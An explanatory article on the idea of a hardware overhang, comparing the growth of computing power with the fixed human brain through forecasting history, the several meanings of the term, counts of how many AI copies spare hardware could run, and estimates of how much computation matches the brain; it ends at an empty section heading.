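# Hardware overhang and the growth of computing power relative to the human brain

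## The fixed brain and the improving computer

The human brain has about as many nerve cells as it did several thousand years ago, and it still runs on about 20 watts. The amount of computation a dollar buys, by contrast, grows many times over in a decade. Since the 1970s, forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have compared these two facts to estimate when, and how abruptly, machines might match human abilities. The idea of a hardware overhang came out of this comparison. If computers exceed the brain's computing power before anyone has the right software, much spare hardware will already exist when the software works.

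### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The brain's nerve cells, or neurons, signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels down a branching fibre called the axon to synapses, the junctions with other neurons. When a spike reaches a synapse, the sending neuron may release chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire a spike of its own. Carlsmith (2020) gives round numbers of 10^11 neurons (a hundred billion) and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy after talks with more than 30 experts.

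The number of neurons in the human brain is less certain than the popular figure of 86 billion suggests. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces that figure to a study of only four men's brains, which puts the average somewhere between 73 and 99 billion. Another group used the same method on five women's brains and got a range of 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has a good explanation for the difference. This uncertainty hardly matters for comparisons with computers, because the neuron counts differ by at most a factor of 1.6, while estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of ten, a hundred or more.

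Firing rates matter more. A neuron can in principle fire about 500 times a second, but it rarely comes near that. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) gives an average of 4 spikes a second, while Carlsmith prefers 0.1 to 1. *MTL neurons phase-lock to human hippocampal theta* reports a median of 2 spikes a second across 1,854 units recorded with electrodes in people's brains. The true average may be lower than many recordings imply. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* explains that experimenters used to push a single electrode through the cortex until they found an active cell, which biased the data towards fast-firing neurons.

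The brain's energy supply also suggests low average firing rates. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) reports that an average above about 3.1 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the brain normally consumes. An average of 4 would exceed that limit. The paper also reports that the brain lacks the energy to have more than about 1% of its neurons firing at once. At Carlsmith's lower rates, between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes reach synapses each second across the whole brain. Converting that count into computer operations requires further assumptions, which account for most of the disagreement about the brain's computing power.

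The brain uses little power by a computer's standards but a lot by an animal's. It makes up about 2% of the body's weight and takes about 20% of its energy. Sharna Jamadar, a neuroscientist at Monash University, and colleagues reviewed the evidence and concluded that effortful tasks use only 5% more energy than rest. Much of the remaining energy goes to keeping a steady voltage across cell membranes, so that neurons are ready to fire. This takes at least half of the brain's total energy according to Quanta Magazine, and closer to two fifths in the breakdown that Sandberg cites.

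Scarce energy also helps to explain why neurons are so slow. The neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey told Quanta that evolution favoured the most information per unit of energy rather than per second. A spike that arrives at a synapse triggers a release of chemicals only about 20% of the time. Cooling is also limited, Sandberg notes, because the blood that carries heat away from the brain arrives already at body temperature. A computer's designers can add more electricity and better cooling. Nvidia's Titan X, a graphics card that Sandberg mentions, drew 250 watts, more than twelve times as much as a brain.

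### How little the brain has changed

Neurons can't be counted in fossils, so the evidence that the brain has stayed much the same comes from skull volumes, and anthropologists disagree about the details. In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues argued that human brains shrank about 3,000 years ago, perhaps because people in complex societies could rely on knowledge that others held. Villmoare and Grabowski reanalyzed the same skulls in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?* (2022). They averaged the volumes by century, found no shrinkage, and called brain size "remarkably stable" over 300,000 years.

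DeSilva's group replied in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) that averaging by century gives one odd skull from a thinly sampled century as much weight as hundreds of skulls from a well-sampled one. Using a revised collection, they estimated that brains lost 100 to 150 cubic centimetres, roughly a tenth of their volume, over the last 10,000 years. Some ninety years of earlier skull measurements also support the reply, so a modest shrinkage seems more likely. The two sides disagree about whether brains stayed the same size or shrank by a tenth, but neither finds that they grew.

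Human brain size has increased slightly in recent generations. *Trends in Intracranial and Cerebral Volumes of Framingham Heart Study Participants Born 1930 to 1970* (DeCarli, Maillard and colleagues, 2024) compared brain scans of 3,226 people from a long-running health study in Massachusetts. The space inside the skull was 6.6% larger in people born in the 1970s than in those born in the 1930s, which the researchers attributed to better conditions in early life. Cortical grey matter, which contains the cell bodies of the cortex's neurons, was only 2.2% larger, and that trend was too weak to distinguish from no change.

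Nor does a bigger brain reliably contain more neurons. Among the five women's brains that Goriely examined, the second lightest had the most. People have of course learned a great deal in the last few thousand years, and writing and schools have changed what they can do with their brains. The organ itself is about what it was. (Drugs, implants or a software copy of a brain might one day loosen this limit, but none of them has yet made the brain a moving target in the way that computers are.)

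### Chips, models and FLOP/s

The usual unit of computing speed in this subject is the FLOP/s. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. A chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s does nearly 9 × 10^19 FLOP of work in a day.

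The unit leaves out memory and the speed at which data moves in and out of it. Carlsmith points out that a computer needs both, and a chip short of either will sit idle much of the time. Manufacturers' figures are peak speeds, which real programs seldom reach. The figures also depend on precision, the number of binary digits (bits) the chip uses for each number, since most AI chips work faster on shorter numbers.

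Most AI runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first built these chips to draw images, which requires doing the same simple calculation on many points at once, and neural networks need much the same thing. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) describes GPUs as the primary hardware for training AI systems, though Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips. Nvidia's H100, which performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, has become a common yardstick, and analysts now express the size of data centres in H100-equivalents. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI that tracks the inputs to AI, puts the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

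Chips are hardware, and they need software to tell them what to do. In most modern AI, nobody writes the important part of the software by hand. Developers set up a model, which is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, and then run a training procedure that makes small changes to those numbers again and again until the model's outputs improve. Carlsmith describes training as turning computation and data into software that people would not otherwise know how to write. Training takes a lot of repetition. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go, trained on about 5 million games.

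Running a finished model to answer questions or do work is called inference. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce the model, while inference compute is the rate, in FLOP/s, needed to keep it running. A FLOP/s estimate for the human brain corresponds to inference compute. It suggests how large a computer would have to be to run software as capable as a person, but not how much computation, data and ingenuity it would take to produce that software. Carlsmith gives the same caution about the brain estimates. Training and inference compute are still connected, because training a model involves running it many times.

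### How doubling works

Hardware improves exponentially. Suppose $1,000 buys a computer that performs one trillion operations a second, and the speed $1,000 can buy doubles every two years. The same money buys 32 trillion operations a second after ten years, 1,024 trillion after twenty, and 32,768 trillion after thirty. If the speed instead grew by one trillion operations a second every two years, it would reach 16 trillion after thirty years.

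A quantity that starts at C and doubles every T years grows exponentially, reaching C × 2^(t/T) after t years. It takes about 3.3 doubling times to grow tenfold, or by one order of magnitude, whatever its starting level.

Real chips have lately improved a little faster than in the example. Epoch AI estimates that the inflation-adjusted computing performance per dollar of AI chips has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in just under six years and about 54-fold in ten. Epoch's plausible range is 36% to 66% a year, which would give a gain of between about 22-fold and 159-fold over ten years. Three years of data are a weak basis for a ten-year projection.

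The same arithmetic shows why forecasters have been willing to work with very rough figures for the brain. If hardware grows tenfold in six years, an estimate of the brain's computing power that is ten times too low makes the forecast date only six years too early. The uncertainty over the number of neurons shifts the date by a little more than one year. At this rate, computing power grows by 6.6% in about two months, while skulls took four decades to grow by that much.

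### Why forecasters compared the two

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began comparing computers with the brain after working on simple computer vision in the early 1970s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to do even this one job in real time, let alone the work of a whole nervous system. In later terms, Moravec thought AI was hardware-limited. Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought it was software-limited, because existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence but the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs.

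In a 1978 article, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec estimated that computers were a million times less powerful than intelligent nervous systems and that engineers could close the gap in ten years. He raised his estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold between 1974 and the late 1990s, to 10^14 operations a second. He also adopted a later date, forecasting in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s.

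The method was appealing because the price of computation was easy to plot and followed a fairly regular trend, whereas nobody knew how to measure progress towards intelligent software. The brain was the only known system with general human abilities, and its capacity was not growing. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, estimated that the information-handling capacity of computers was growing about ten million times faster than that of nervous systems had grown during evolution. On a graph, the steep line for computers would cross the flat line for the brain at a particular date. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were among those who took up the approach. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used estimates of the brain's processing power in a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

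Two conclusions came out of this work. The first is that hardware parity leads to human-level AI. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) set out the argument for this, which Moravec and others had made in various forms. According to this argument, processing power beyond that of the human brain will become inexpensive within a few decades, and someone will probably develop the software within two decades after that. Human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

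The second conclusion is that if software is the bottleneck, then by the time it works there may be enough hardware to run it at far more than human speed, or to run a great many copies. Salamon (2011), then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, observed that a biological mind runs at a fixed rate, whereas software can move to whatever hardware is available. Sandberg argued in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), that an early AI breakthrough is therefore likely to unfold more slowly and predictably than a late one.

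The two conclusions rely on the same hardware trend but differ on software. In the first, cheap hardware leads to the necessary software fairly soon. The second is strongest when the software comes late, because each year of delay adds to the spare computing capacity. The overall question is how much the growth of hardware relative to an unchanging brain helps predict when human-level AI will arrive and how sudden the change will be.

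## What "hardware overhang" means

Forecasters first used "hardware overhang" for the spare computing power that would exist if the software for a powerful AI came late. Writers have since applied the phrase, and its near-synonym "compute overhang", to several other situations, so people who disagree about whether an overhang exists may be talking about different things.

### Enough hardware to run many copies

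The usual reference for the term is *Hardware overhang* (2018), a short wiki entry by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. It defines an overhang as a situation in which, by the time developers have the software for powerful AI systems, there is already enough hardware to run many of them. "Inference overhang" is a more exact name, since the surplus is in hardware for running a finished model. In the opposite case, the software comes first, while hardware is still expensive. Someone builds a powerful AI at great cost, and such systems stay rare until computing gets cheaper.

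AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* describes an overhang as hardware in use for other purposes that becomes available for AI, so the hardware need not be idle. Neither entry gives a threshold for "many" or "large amounts". An estimate of how many copies the surplus could run is more informative than a statement that an overhang exists, because three copies would hardly matter but three million probably would.

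Besides running more copies of an AI, extra hardware can run what Sandberg's 2010 post, *Why early singularities are softer*, calls "fast or big versions". Making a bigger version usually requires training the model again, though developers can let a finished model use more computation on each problem. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) describes AIs that spread across the world's computers until they outnumber people, and that might also think thousands or millions of times faster. Extra copies and faster thinking would use the same chips, so a given stock of hardware can't support the largest population and the highest speed at once.

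Some writers worry more about how many teams could build an advanced AI than about how many copies of it could run. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, defines an overhang as an abundance of cheap, powerful hardware for running AI. His main concern is that small or poorly funded teams could then afford to create a superhuman AI, and that these teams would have less money for safety work and be less visible to regulators.

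### Enough hardware to train something bigger

In debates about pausing AI, "overhang" usually refers to training. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) uses the word for how much more capable leading laboratories could quickly make their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by using more training compute. This training overhang is naturally measured in orders of magnitude. If the largest training run so far took 10^26 FLOP and a laboratory could run one of 10^28 FLOP within a few months, the overhang is two orders of magnitude.

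Heninger (2023) describes the worry behind this usage in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* If governments banned all progress in AI capabilities for five years, hardware would improve in the meantime, and developers could train new systems with far more compute than before as soon as the ban was lifted.

A training overhang doesn't require human-level software. A company with mediocre chatbots and a lot of unspent money could have one. Spending that money on a larger training run might produce only a slightly better chatbot, and the company would then have nothing very powerful to copy.

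Developers may find it hard to scale up compute quickly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that the second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre already cost nearly $10 billion, and that uncertain returns discourage investors from paying for a sudden, much larger expansion. According to *Cruxes for overhang*, a 10^28 FLOP training run would also go better for a laboratory that had completed a 10^27 FLOP run a year earlier. A developer that skips the intermediate sizes may therefore get less out of the extra compute than the size of the overhang suggests.

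### Better algorithms for the same machines

A glossary entry on LessWrong, a discussion site that has hosted much of this debate, defines a computing overhang as a situation in which new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones could. Before anyone finds those algorithms, the unused potential is an algorithmic overhang.

The entry's example comes from a 2010 report by scientific advisers to the US president. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became 43 million times faster at solving a benchmark problem in production planning. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. With the algorithms of 2003, a computer from 1988 could have solved the problem about 43,000 times faster than it did.

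In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke reports that Stockfish, a modern chess program, can play on a 1994 personal computer at the level of Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Overall, hippke estimates that better chess algorithms are equivalent to about 100 times more computing power, or ten years of hardware progress. Chess programs based on neural networks adapted less well to slow machines, so the size of an algorithmic overhang depends on the type of algorithm.

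An algorithmic overhang can turn into an inference overhang. If someone discovers how to run a human-level AI on a small fraction of the available hardware, the rest can run more copies of it. But plentiful chips can create an inference overhang even when there are no better algorithms left to find.

### "The hardware is already here"

Many people use the phrase more loosely, to mean that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. When Zach Stein-Perlman, a co-author of AI Impacts' 2022 survey of AI researchers, asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant, this was the most common answer. Stein-Perlman's *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023) argued that people should avoid the term or define it each time, because researchers used it in several ways and readers would misunderstand it. If the term had to have one meaning, Stein-Perlman preferred the training sense.

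Stein-Perlman considered the loose meaning useless. In the comments to *Taboo "compute overhang"*, Stein-Perlman explained to a reader that with arbitrarily good methods, developers could train a human-level AI on very little hardware. "Enough hardware exists" might then have been true decades ago, so the statement is informative only with some assumption about how good the methods are. Stein-Perlman added that forecasts should depend on how much hardware a laboratory uses, and how much it could use if it wanted, rather than on the world's total supply.

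The chess result illustrates the objection. In 1994 some people had enough hardware on their desks for champion-level chess, but it didn't matter to them because nobody had written the program. It would have mattered if the program had been easy to find. One commenter defended a version of the loose meaning on these grounds, defining an overhang as the possibility that researchers are one or a few easy-to-find insights away from building human-level AI with much less compute than the largest training runs have used. The commenter conceded that the idea is fuzzy, because even someone with a complete list of possible designs would not know how long people will take to think of them.

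Jones's definition in *Are we in an AI overhang?* is similar but puts more emphasis on surprise. In an overhang, developers have been able to build transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) for quite some time, but nobody has realised it. When someone finally does, the resulting AI is much more capable than people expected.

The human brain provides another way to make the loose claim definite. AI Impacts' glossary defines human-level hardware as hardware that matches the brain's ability to process information, and human-level software as software that matches the brain's algorithmic efficiency. The claim then becomes that enough hardware exists to run software as efficient as the brain. This version doesn't assume arbitrarily good methods, and it is the one that comparisons between computers and brains can test. It can be true while human-level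 AI is still far off, because it doesn't require that anyone knows how to produce such software.

Another comment separates overhang before human-level AI from overhang after it, because people disagree about when takeoff starts. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats it as starting once human-level AI exists, whereas the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks it starts earlier.

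In the commenter's scheme, there is an overhang before human-level AI to the extent that someone could invent a sufficient algorithm before training runs reach the largest size attainable in the near future. There could already be an overhang if current methods need only more scaling, and less than an effort like the Manhattan Project could provide. There could also be one if current methods are inadequate but researchers have a realistic chance of finding the missing insights. The definition therefore combines a training overhang with an algorithmic one.

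The overhang after human-level AI is the room for improvement in the first such system's algorithms. The commenter first described this as a gap in compute. After a reader asked what the gap was between, the commenter redefined it as how much more intelligence a better design could get from the training compute that produced the first human-level AI. The commenter thought this gap would clearly be smaller if human-level AI came sooner. This is not obvious, because although an earlier system would probably have less compute for better algorithms to exploit, its algorithms might also be further from the best possible ones.

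Neither half of this split refers to the number of copies that could be run, so the inference sense still needs its own name. Usage also remains unsettled. A 2023 comment on AI Impacts' blog said people had become less likely to use "overhang" to mean that inference is cheap, while *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) returned to that meaning on the grounds that it matched the original one. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Newman, 2026) applies the word even to digitised text and to chip factories that could easily switch products, both of which existed before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Stein-Perlman's advice to define the term each time is still sound.

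### Counting the copies

For an inference overhang, a simple formula gives the number of copies:

N = H / h

Here H is the hardware that people can divert to the new AI, and h is the hardware that one copy needs. Both must be in the same unit, such as FLOP/s or H100-equivalents.

Suppose a laboratory with 200,000 H100-equivalents finishes training a human-level model, and each copy needs ten H100-equivalents, or about 10^16 FLOP/s, to work at human speed. If the laboratory can take a quarter of its chips off other work in the first week, H is 50,000 and N is 5,000.

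The answer depends heavily on the choice of H. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents in total, and the model can also run on chips the laboratory doesn't own, either because the laboratory rents them or because their owners have copies of the model's weights.

| Whose hardware counts | Time allowed | Share diverted | H100-equivalents | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's | One week | 25% | 50,000 | 5,000 |
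| The laboratory's | One year | 80% | 160,000 | 16,000 |
| The world's | One week | 1% | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| The world's | One year | 20% | 4,000,000 | 400,000 |

The largest answer is 80 times the smallest, with the same model and the same chips. The first row is relevant to what one company could do in the week after a breakthrough, and the last row to the effect on the world's economy, though after a year there would also be new chips and probably a more efficient model.

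The value of h is also uncertain, and it depends on more than arithmetic speed. devrandom applies the same kind of calculation to an existing language model, dividing a training cluster's output by the speed required of each copy, and gets more than a million copies. A commenter objected that memory is often the tighter limit. Copies on the same chips can share the model's trained numbers, but each copy also needs its own record of what it has read and written so far. The right h is therefore the number of chips needed for arithmetic or the number needed for memory, whichever is larger. In the invented example, if the arithmetic needs ten chips but the record fills the memory of twenty, the laboratory can run 2,500 copies in the first week.

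The laboratory could also run fewer copies faster. If a copy with ten times as many chips thinks ten times as fast, 50,000 chips support 5,000 copies at human speed, 500 at ten times human speed or 50 at a hundred times. The total thinking done per day is the same. Many copies suit work that divides easily, such as checking 5,000 separate documents, while faster copies are better for a long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before.

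In practice, adding chips usually makes it easier to run more copies of a model than to run one copy faster. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) after another, and extra chips don't let it write later tokens before earlier ones. devrandom's example of a fast copy uses a different kind of processor, the GroqChip, which produced 300 tokens a second for a single copy of a model. The post assumes that each ordinary copy needs 40 a second. A world full of ordinary GPUs might therefore have a large overhang for extra copies but a small one for extra speed.

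### Three hard cases

Some models take far more computing power to train than to run. A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 GPUs, whereas running it takes about 8. By those figures, the training hardware could run about 1,250 copies at once. The developer would therefore have an inference overhang as soon as training finished, even if it had used every chip it could get and so had no training overhang. Sandberg did not anticipate this in his 2010 post, which predicted that an AI arriving early, at the limit of what researchers could afford, would leave little computing power for further copies.

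The commenter also expected the mismatch to grow. A model three times larger takes about nine times as much computation to train, because developers also train larger models on more data, but only three times as much to run. However, the developer might not run the 1,250 copies if it prefers to use the same chips to train the next model right away.

Now suppose a single running copy fills the developer's whole data centre. For that developer, N is 1 and there is no inference overhang. If the world has forty data centres of that size, at most forty copies could run, and only if every owner cooperated. AI Impacts describes a similar case, in which a powerful AI is expensive and therefore rare.

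A participant in *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, a 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's book, argued that if extra hardware is cheap and helpful, a project will already be using a lot of it before its AI reaches human level. Another participant replied that the right algorithm might be so unlike earlier ones that it fails completely until it suddenly works, but admitted that this sudden jump would need its own explanation. The first participant's argument counts against a large reserve of unused hardware for making one AI bigger. It is weaker against a reserve for running extra copies of a model like GPT-4, because the project can run them on the chips it used for training once training ends.

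Commenters on Stein-Perlman's post listed several meanings of "overhang", including the prospect that developers would quickly cut an AI's computing needs once it worked. If engineers reduced h a hundredfold within a year, the data centre that one copy had filled would hold a hundred, and the algorithmic overhang would have become an inference overhang.

Chips already rented out are harder to classify. AI Impacts' definition covers hardware that people can divert, so these chips count, but only from the date when the new user can get them. A laboratory that serves customers with its own older model can switch its chips to the new model almost at once. Chips that a cloud company has leased to other firms for several years are available only if those firms agree to give them up, and a rival laboratory in the middle of a training run may refuse at any price.

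Owners sometimes hand over hardware on a large scale. Newman reported in May 2026 that xAI couldn't make use of its Colossus 1 data centre and was handing it to Anthropic, a competitor. If a copy of a human-level AI could earn more than the rent on ten chips, many other owners would have a reason to do the same as their leases ran out. In the invented example, this could increase the number of copies from 20,000 in the first week to 400,000 after a year.

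## How much computing power matches a human brain

The number of copies of a program that a stock of hardware can run depends on how much computing power each copy needs. Nobody knows that figure for software with general human abilities, so forecasters estimate it from the brain. Their estimates range from about 10^12 to more than 10^20 operations a second, and are far higher for simulations of the brain's chemistry. They vary so widely because converting brain activity into arithmetic operations requires deciding which activities matter and how many operations would do the same job, and neuroscientists don't agree on either.

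### Moravec's retina calculation

Moravec started with the retina, which does something he already knew how to program. It is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and its roughly 100 million neurons perform the first stage of vision. About a million nerve fibres carry the results to the brain, each for one patch of the image. Moravec treated each fibre's signal as the detection of an edge or a movement, repeated about ten times a second.

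Robot vision programs did similar work. According to Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, they needed about 100 computer instructions per detection. Matching the retina would therefore take

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10^9 instructions a second,

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, and multiplying by 100,000 gives 10^14 instructions a second. An instruction isn't exactly a FLOP, but the difference is probably small beside the other uncertainties.

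Moravec's estimate works out to only 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, but his estimate was for efficient programs that do the work of about a thousand neurons at a time without copying each cell.

Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is the weaker half of the argument. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called this step a "risky extrapolation". Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compares several other ways to scale up. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Depending on the scaling method, Moravec's retina figure implies 10^12 to 10^15 for the whole brain.

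Sandberg objected in 1998 that the retina and the brain differ too much in structure to compare by volume, and preferred to count neurons. Moravec replied that neurons in the retina are unusually small and close together. He also suspected that the retina had evolved to do more computation for its size than average brain tissue, because vision matters so much to survival. If so, the estimate of 10^14 is too high.

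### From the retina to machine vision

Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina can anticipate where a moving object will be, and it responds when an expected flash doesn't appear. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict the spikes that the retina's output cells produce, and Carlsmith calculated how much computing power two of these networks would need.

The first network, trained on salamander retinas, would use about 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict 2,500 output cells, or roughly 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. A network for primate retinas needs about 10^5 FLOP for every 0.83 milliseconds, or about 10^8 FLOP/s. Carlsmith assigned all of this to a single cell because it was unclear how many cells could share the network. With a million output cells, the whole retina would need 10^13 FLOP/s by the first estimate or 10^14 by the second. These figures are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's,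 and scaling them up to the brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

Some of the gap must come from functions that Moravec left out, but it would be surprising if they needed 10,000 times as much computing power as the ones he included. Predicting every spike is also harder than extracting useful information from an image. No one had shown that the networks needed to be so large, and an image classifier that processed larger images, in colour, used about half as much computing power as the salamander network. Carlsmith therefore treats the retina networks as only weak evidence for a high figure.

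Another estimate starts from that classifier, EfficientNet-B2, which uses about 10^9 FLOP to assign a picture to one of 1,000 categories. People can recognise about ten images a second, and running the classifier at that speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. Extending this figure to the whole brain requires guessing how much of the brain's capacity goes into a comparable task, and how much more computation the classifier would need to be as good as a person. People recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of object and cope better with unusual pictures.

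The visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes, contains perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. If 1% of its capacity goes into classifying images, that is between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's. If the classifier also needs 100 times more computation to match a person, the estimate for the whole brain is

10^10 × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

With other guesses, Carlsmith gets figures from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. He calls the inputs "very made-up", and it isn't clear that the share of capacity has a true value. He compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The estimate also depends on the choice of program, since one that also found where the objects were in a picture used 300 times as much computation as the classifier.

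In 2019 estimates that Carlsmith reports, Eric Drexler, a researcher who writes about nanotechnology and AI, used speech recognition and translation instead of vision. A speech recogniser ran on 10^9 FLOP/s, and Drexler thought the same task took more than 0.1% of the brain, which implies less than 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. A translation program used 10^11 FLOP/s to translate one sentence per second. If that task takes 1% of the brain, the whole brain comes to 10^13 FLOP/s. Drexler concluded that a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain's raw capacity. Like the estimate based on vision, his calculations depend on a guess about how much of the brain a task uses, and a tenfold error in that guess produces a tenfold error in the answer.

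### Counting spikes

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computing power needed to model the brain's cells in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. This doesn't require knowing what each part of the brain is for. The method assumes that a process inside a cell matters only if it changes the signals the cell sends to others, so a model can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry.

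Most of the signals are spikes arriving at synapses. Carlsmith multiplies the number of synapses by the average number of spikes that each receives per second and by the FLOP needed to represent one arrival:

- Low: 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes a second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s
- High: 10^15 synapses × 1 spike a second × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP/s

One FLOP is enough if a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, the strength of the synapse, because the computer then only has to add one number to a running total. The number needn't be precise, since most of the estimates Carlsmith found put the information in a synapse at about five bits or fewer. He guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough.

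The upper figure of 100 FLOP is less firmly grounded. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP for modeling how a spike's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and Carlsmith raised this to 100 in case he had missed some complications. The upper figure is therefore largely a safety margin, yet it accounts for two of the four orders of magnitude between 10^13 and 10^17.

Many earlier forecasters did the same multiplication with different inputs. In 1998 Bostrom estimated 10^17 operations a second by assuming that signals cross each synapse 100 times a second, far more than the brain's energy supply allows. With one signal per synapse a second, his other numbers give about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second. Agreement among such estimates is only weak evidence that they are right, because they all depend on the same assumption about what to count.

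A model must also work out when each neuron fires. Neurons are thousands of times less numerous than synapses, but this doesn't make them cheap to model. A typical synapse receives at most about one spike a second, whereas a simulation may update every neuron a thousand times a second or more. The cost for 10^11 neurons depends on the model:

| Model of a neuron | Computation per neuron | Whole brain |
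|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold rule, as in artificial neural networks | 1 FLOP every 10 milliseconds | 10^13 FLOP/s |
| Izhikevich model, which reproduces many observed firing patterns | 13 FLOP every millisecond | About 10^15 FLOP/s |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which represents currents through the cell membrane | 120 FLOP every 0.1 milliseconds | About 10^17 FLOP/s |

Carlsmith expects that many computational neuroscientists would consider the Hodgkin–Huxley model more detailed than necessary for reproducing the brain's abilities.

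Brains also learn while they work, mainly by strengthening and weakening synapses. A classic rule, which adjusts a synapse according to the activity of the neurons it connects, takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. The standard training method for artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. More elaborate models, which represent each synapse's changes on several timescales, might multiply the computation by up to 30. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning and regards this as one of the least certain parts of the estimate.

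The brain has other ways of sending signals, but they probably add little to the computing power needed to match it. Many of its chemical messengers spread slowly and affect whole groups of cells. A neuron may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet of one of the larger messengers. Non-neuronal cells, or glia, are about as numerous as neurons, and some seem to process information, but by one estimate each uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Carlsmith leaves his overall range at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Adding up the separate compute requirements would roughly triple both ends, but he considers that adjustment false precision.

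### Reasons the count could be too low

The most striking evidence for a higher figure comes from a 2020 study by Beniaguev and colleagues, which Carlsmith discusses. They trained a neural network to imitate a detailed computer simulation of one cortical neuron. This required a seven-layer network, which needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to run. If every neuron in the brain required as much, the total would be about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

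The difficulty came from NMDA receptors, one type of receptor at the synapses. When the researchers removed their effects from the simulated neuron, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer could imitate it. This result makes it harder to dismiss the complexity of real neurons, but it doesn't establish that the brain needs 10^21 FLOP/s. The researchers thought a smaller network might work. Also, predicting something can take far more computation than the thing usefully performs. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which can't replace a supercomputer even though forecasting it may require one. The researchers proposed testing a neuron's abilities directly by trying to teach a living one to classify handwritten digits, which a network of this kind can do.

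Modelling the brain in finer time steps would also raise the estimate. Carlsmith assumes that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. If a model had to update all 10^14 to 10^15 synapses every millisecond, it would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. Some neurons are more precise still, such as those owls use to locate sounds, which respond to timing differences of less than ten millionths of a second. Such precision may be confined to a few specialised circuits, in which case it would hardly affect the total.

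Dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, may do some processing before the signals reach the cell body. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested why this might require little extra computation. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs at one FLOP each and then applies a firing rule that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and apply the same kind of rule before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120.

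However, this comparison counts computation for every input at every step. In the spike-counting estimate, a neuron with 1,000 inputs may receive only one spike per millisecond, which takes one FLOP to process. Recalculating a hundred branches every millisecond would then require at least a hundred times as much computation. Carlsmith considers dendrites the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to model when neurons fire.

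### Reasons it could be too high

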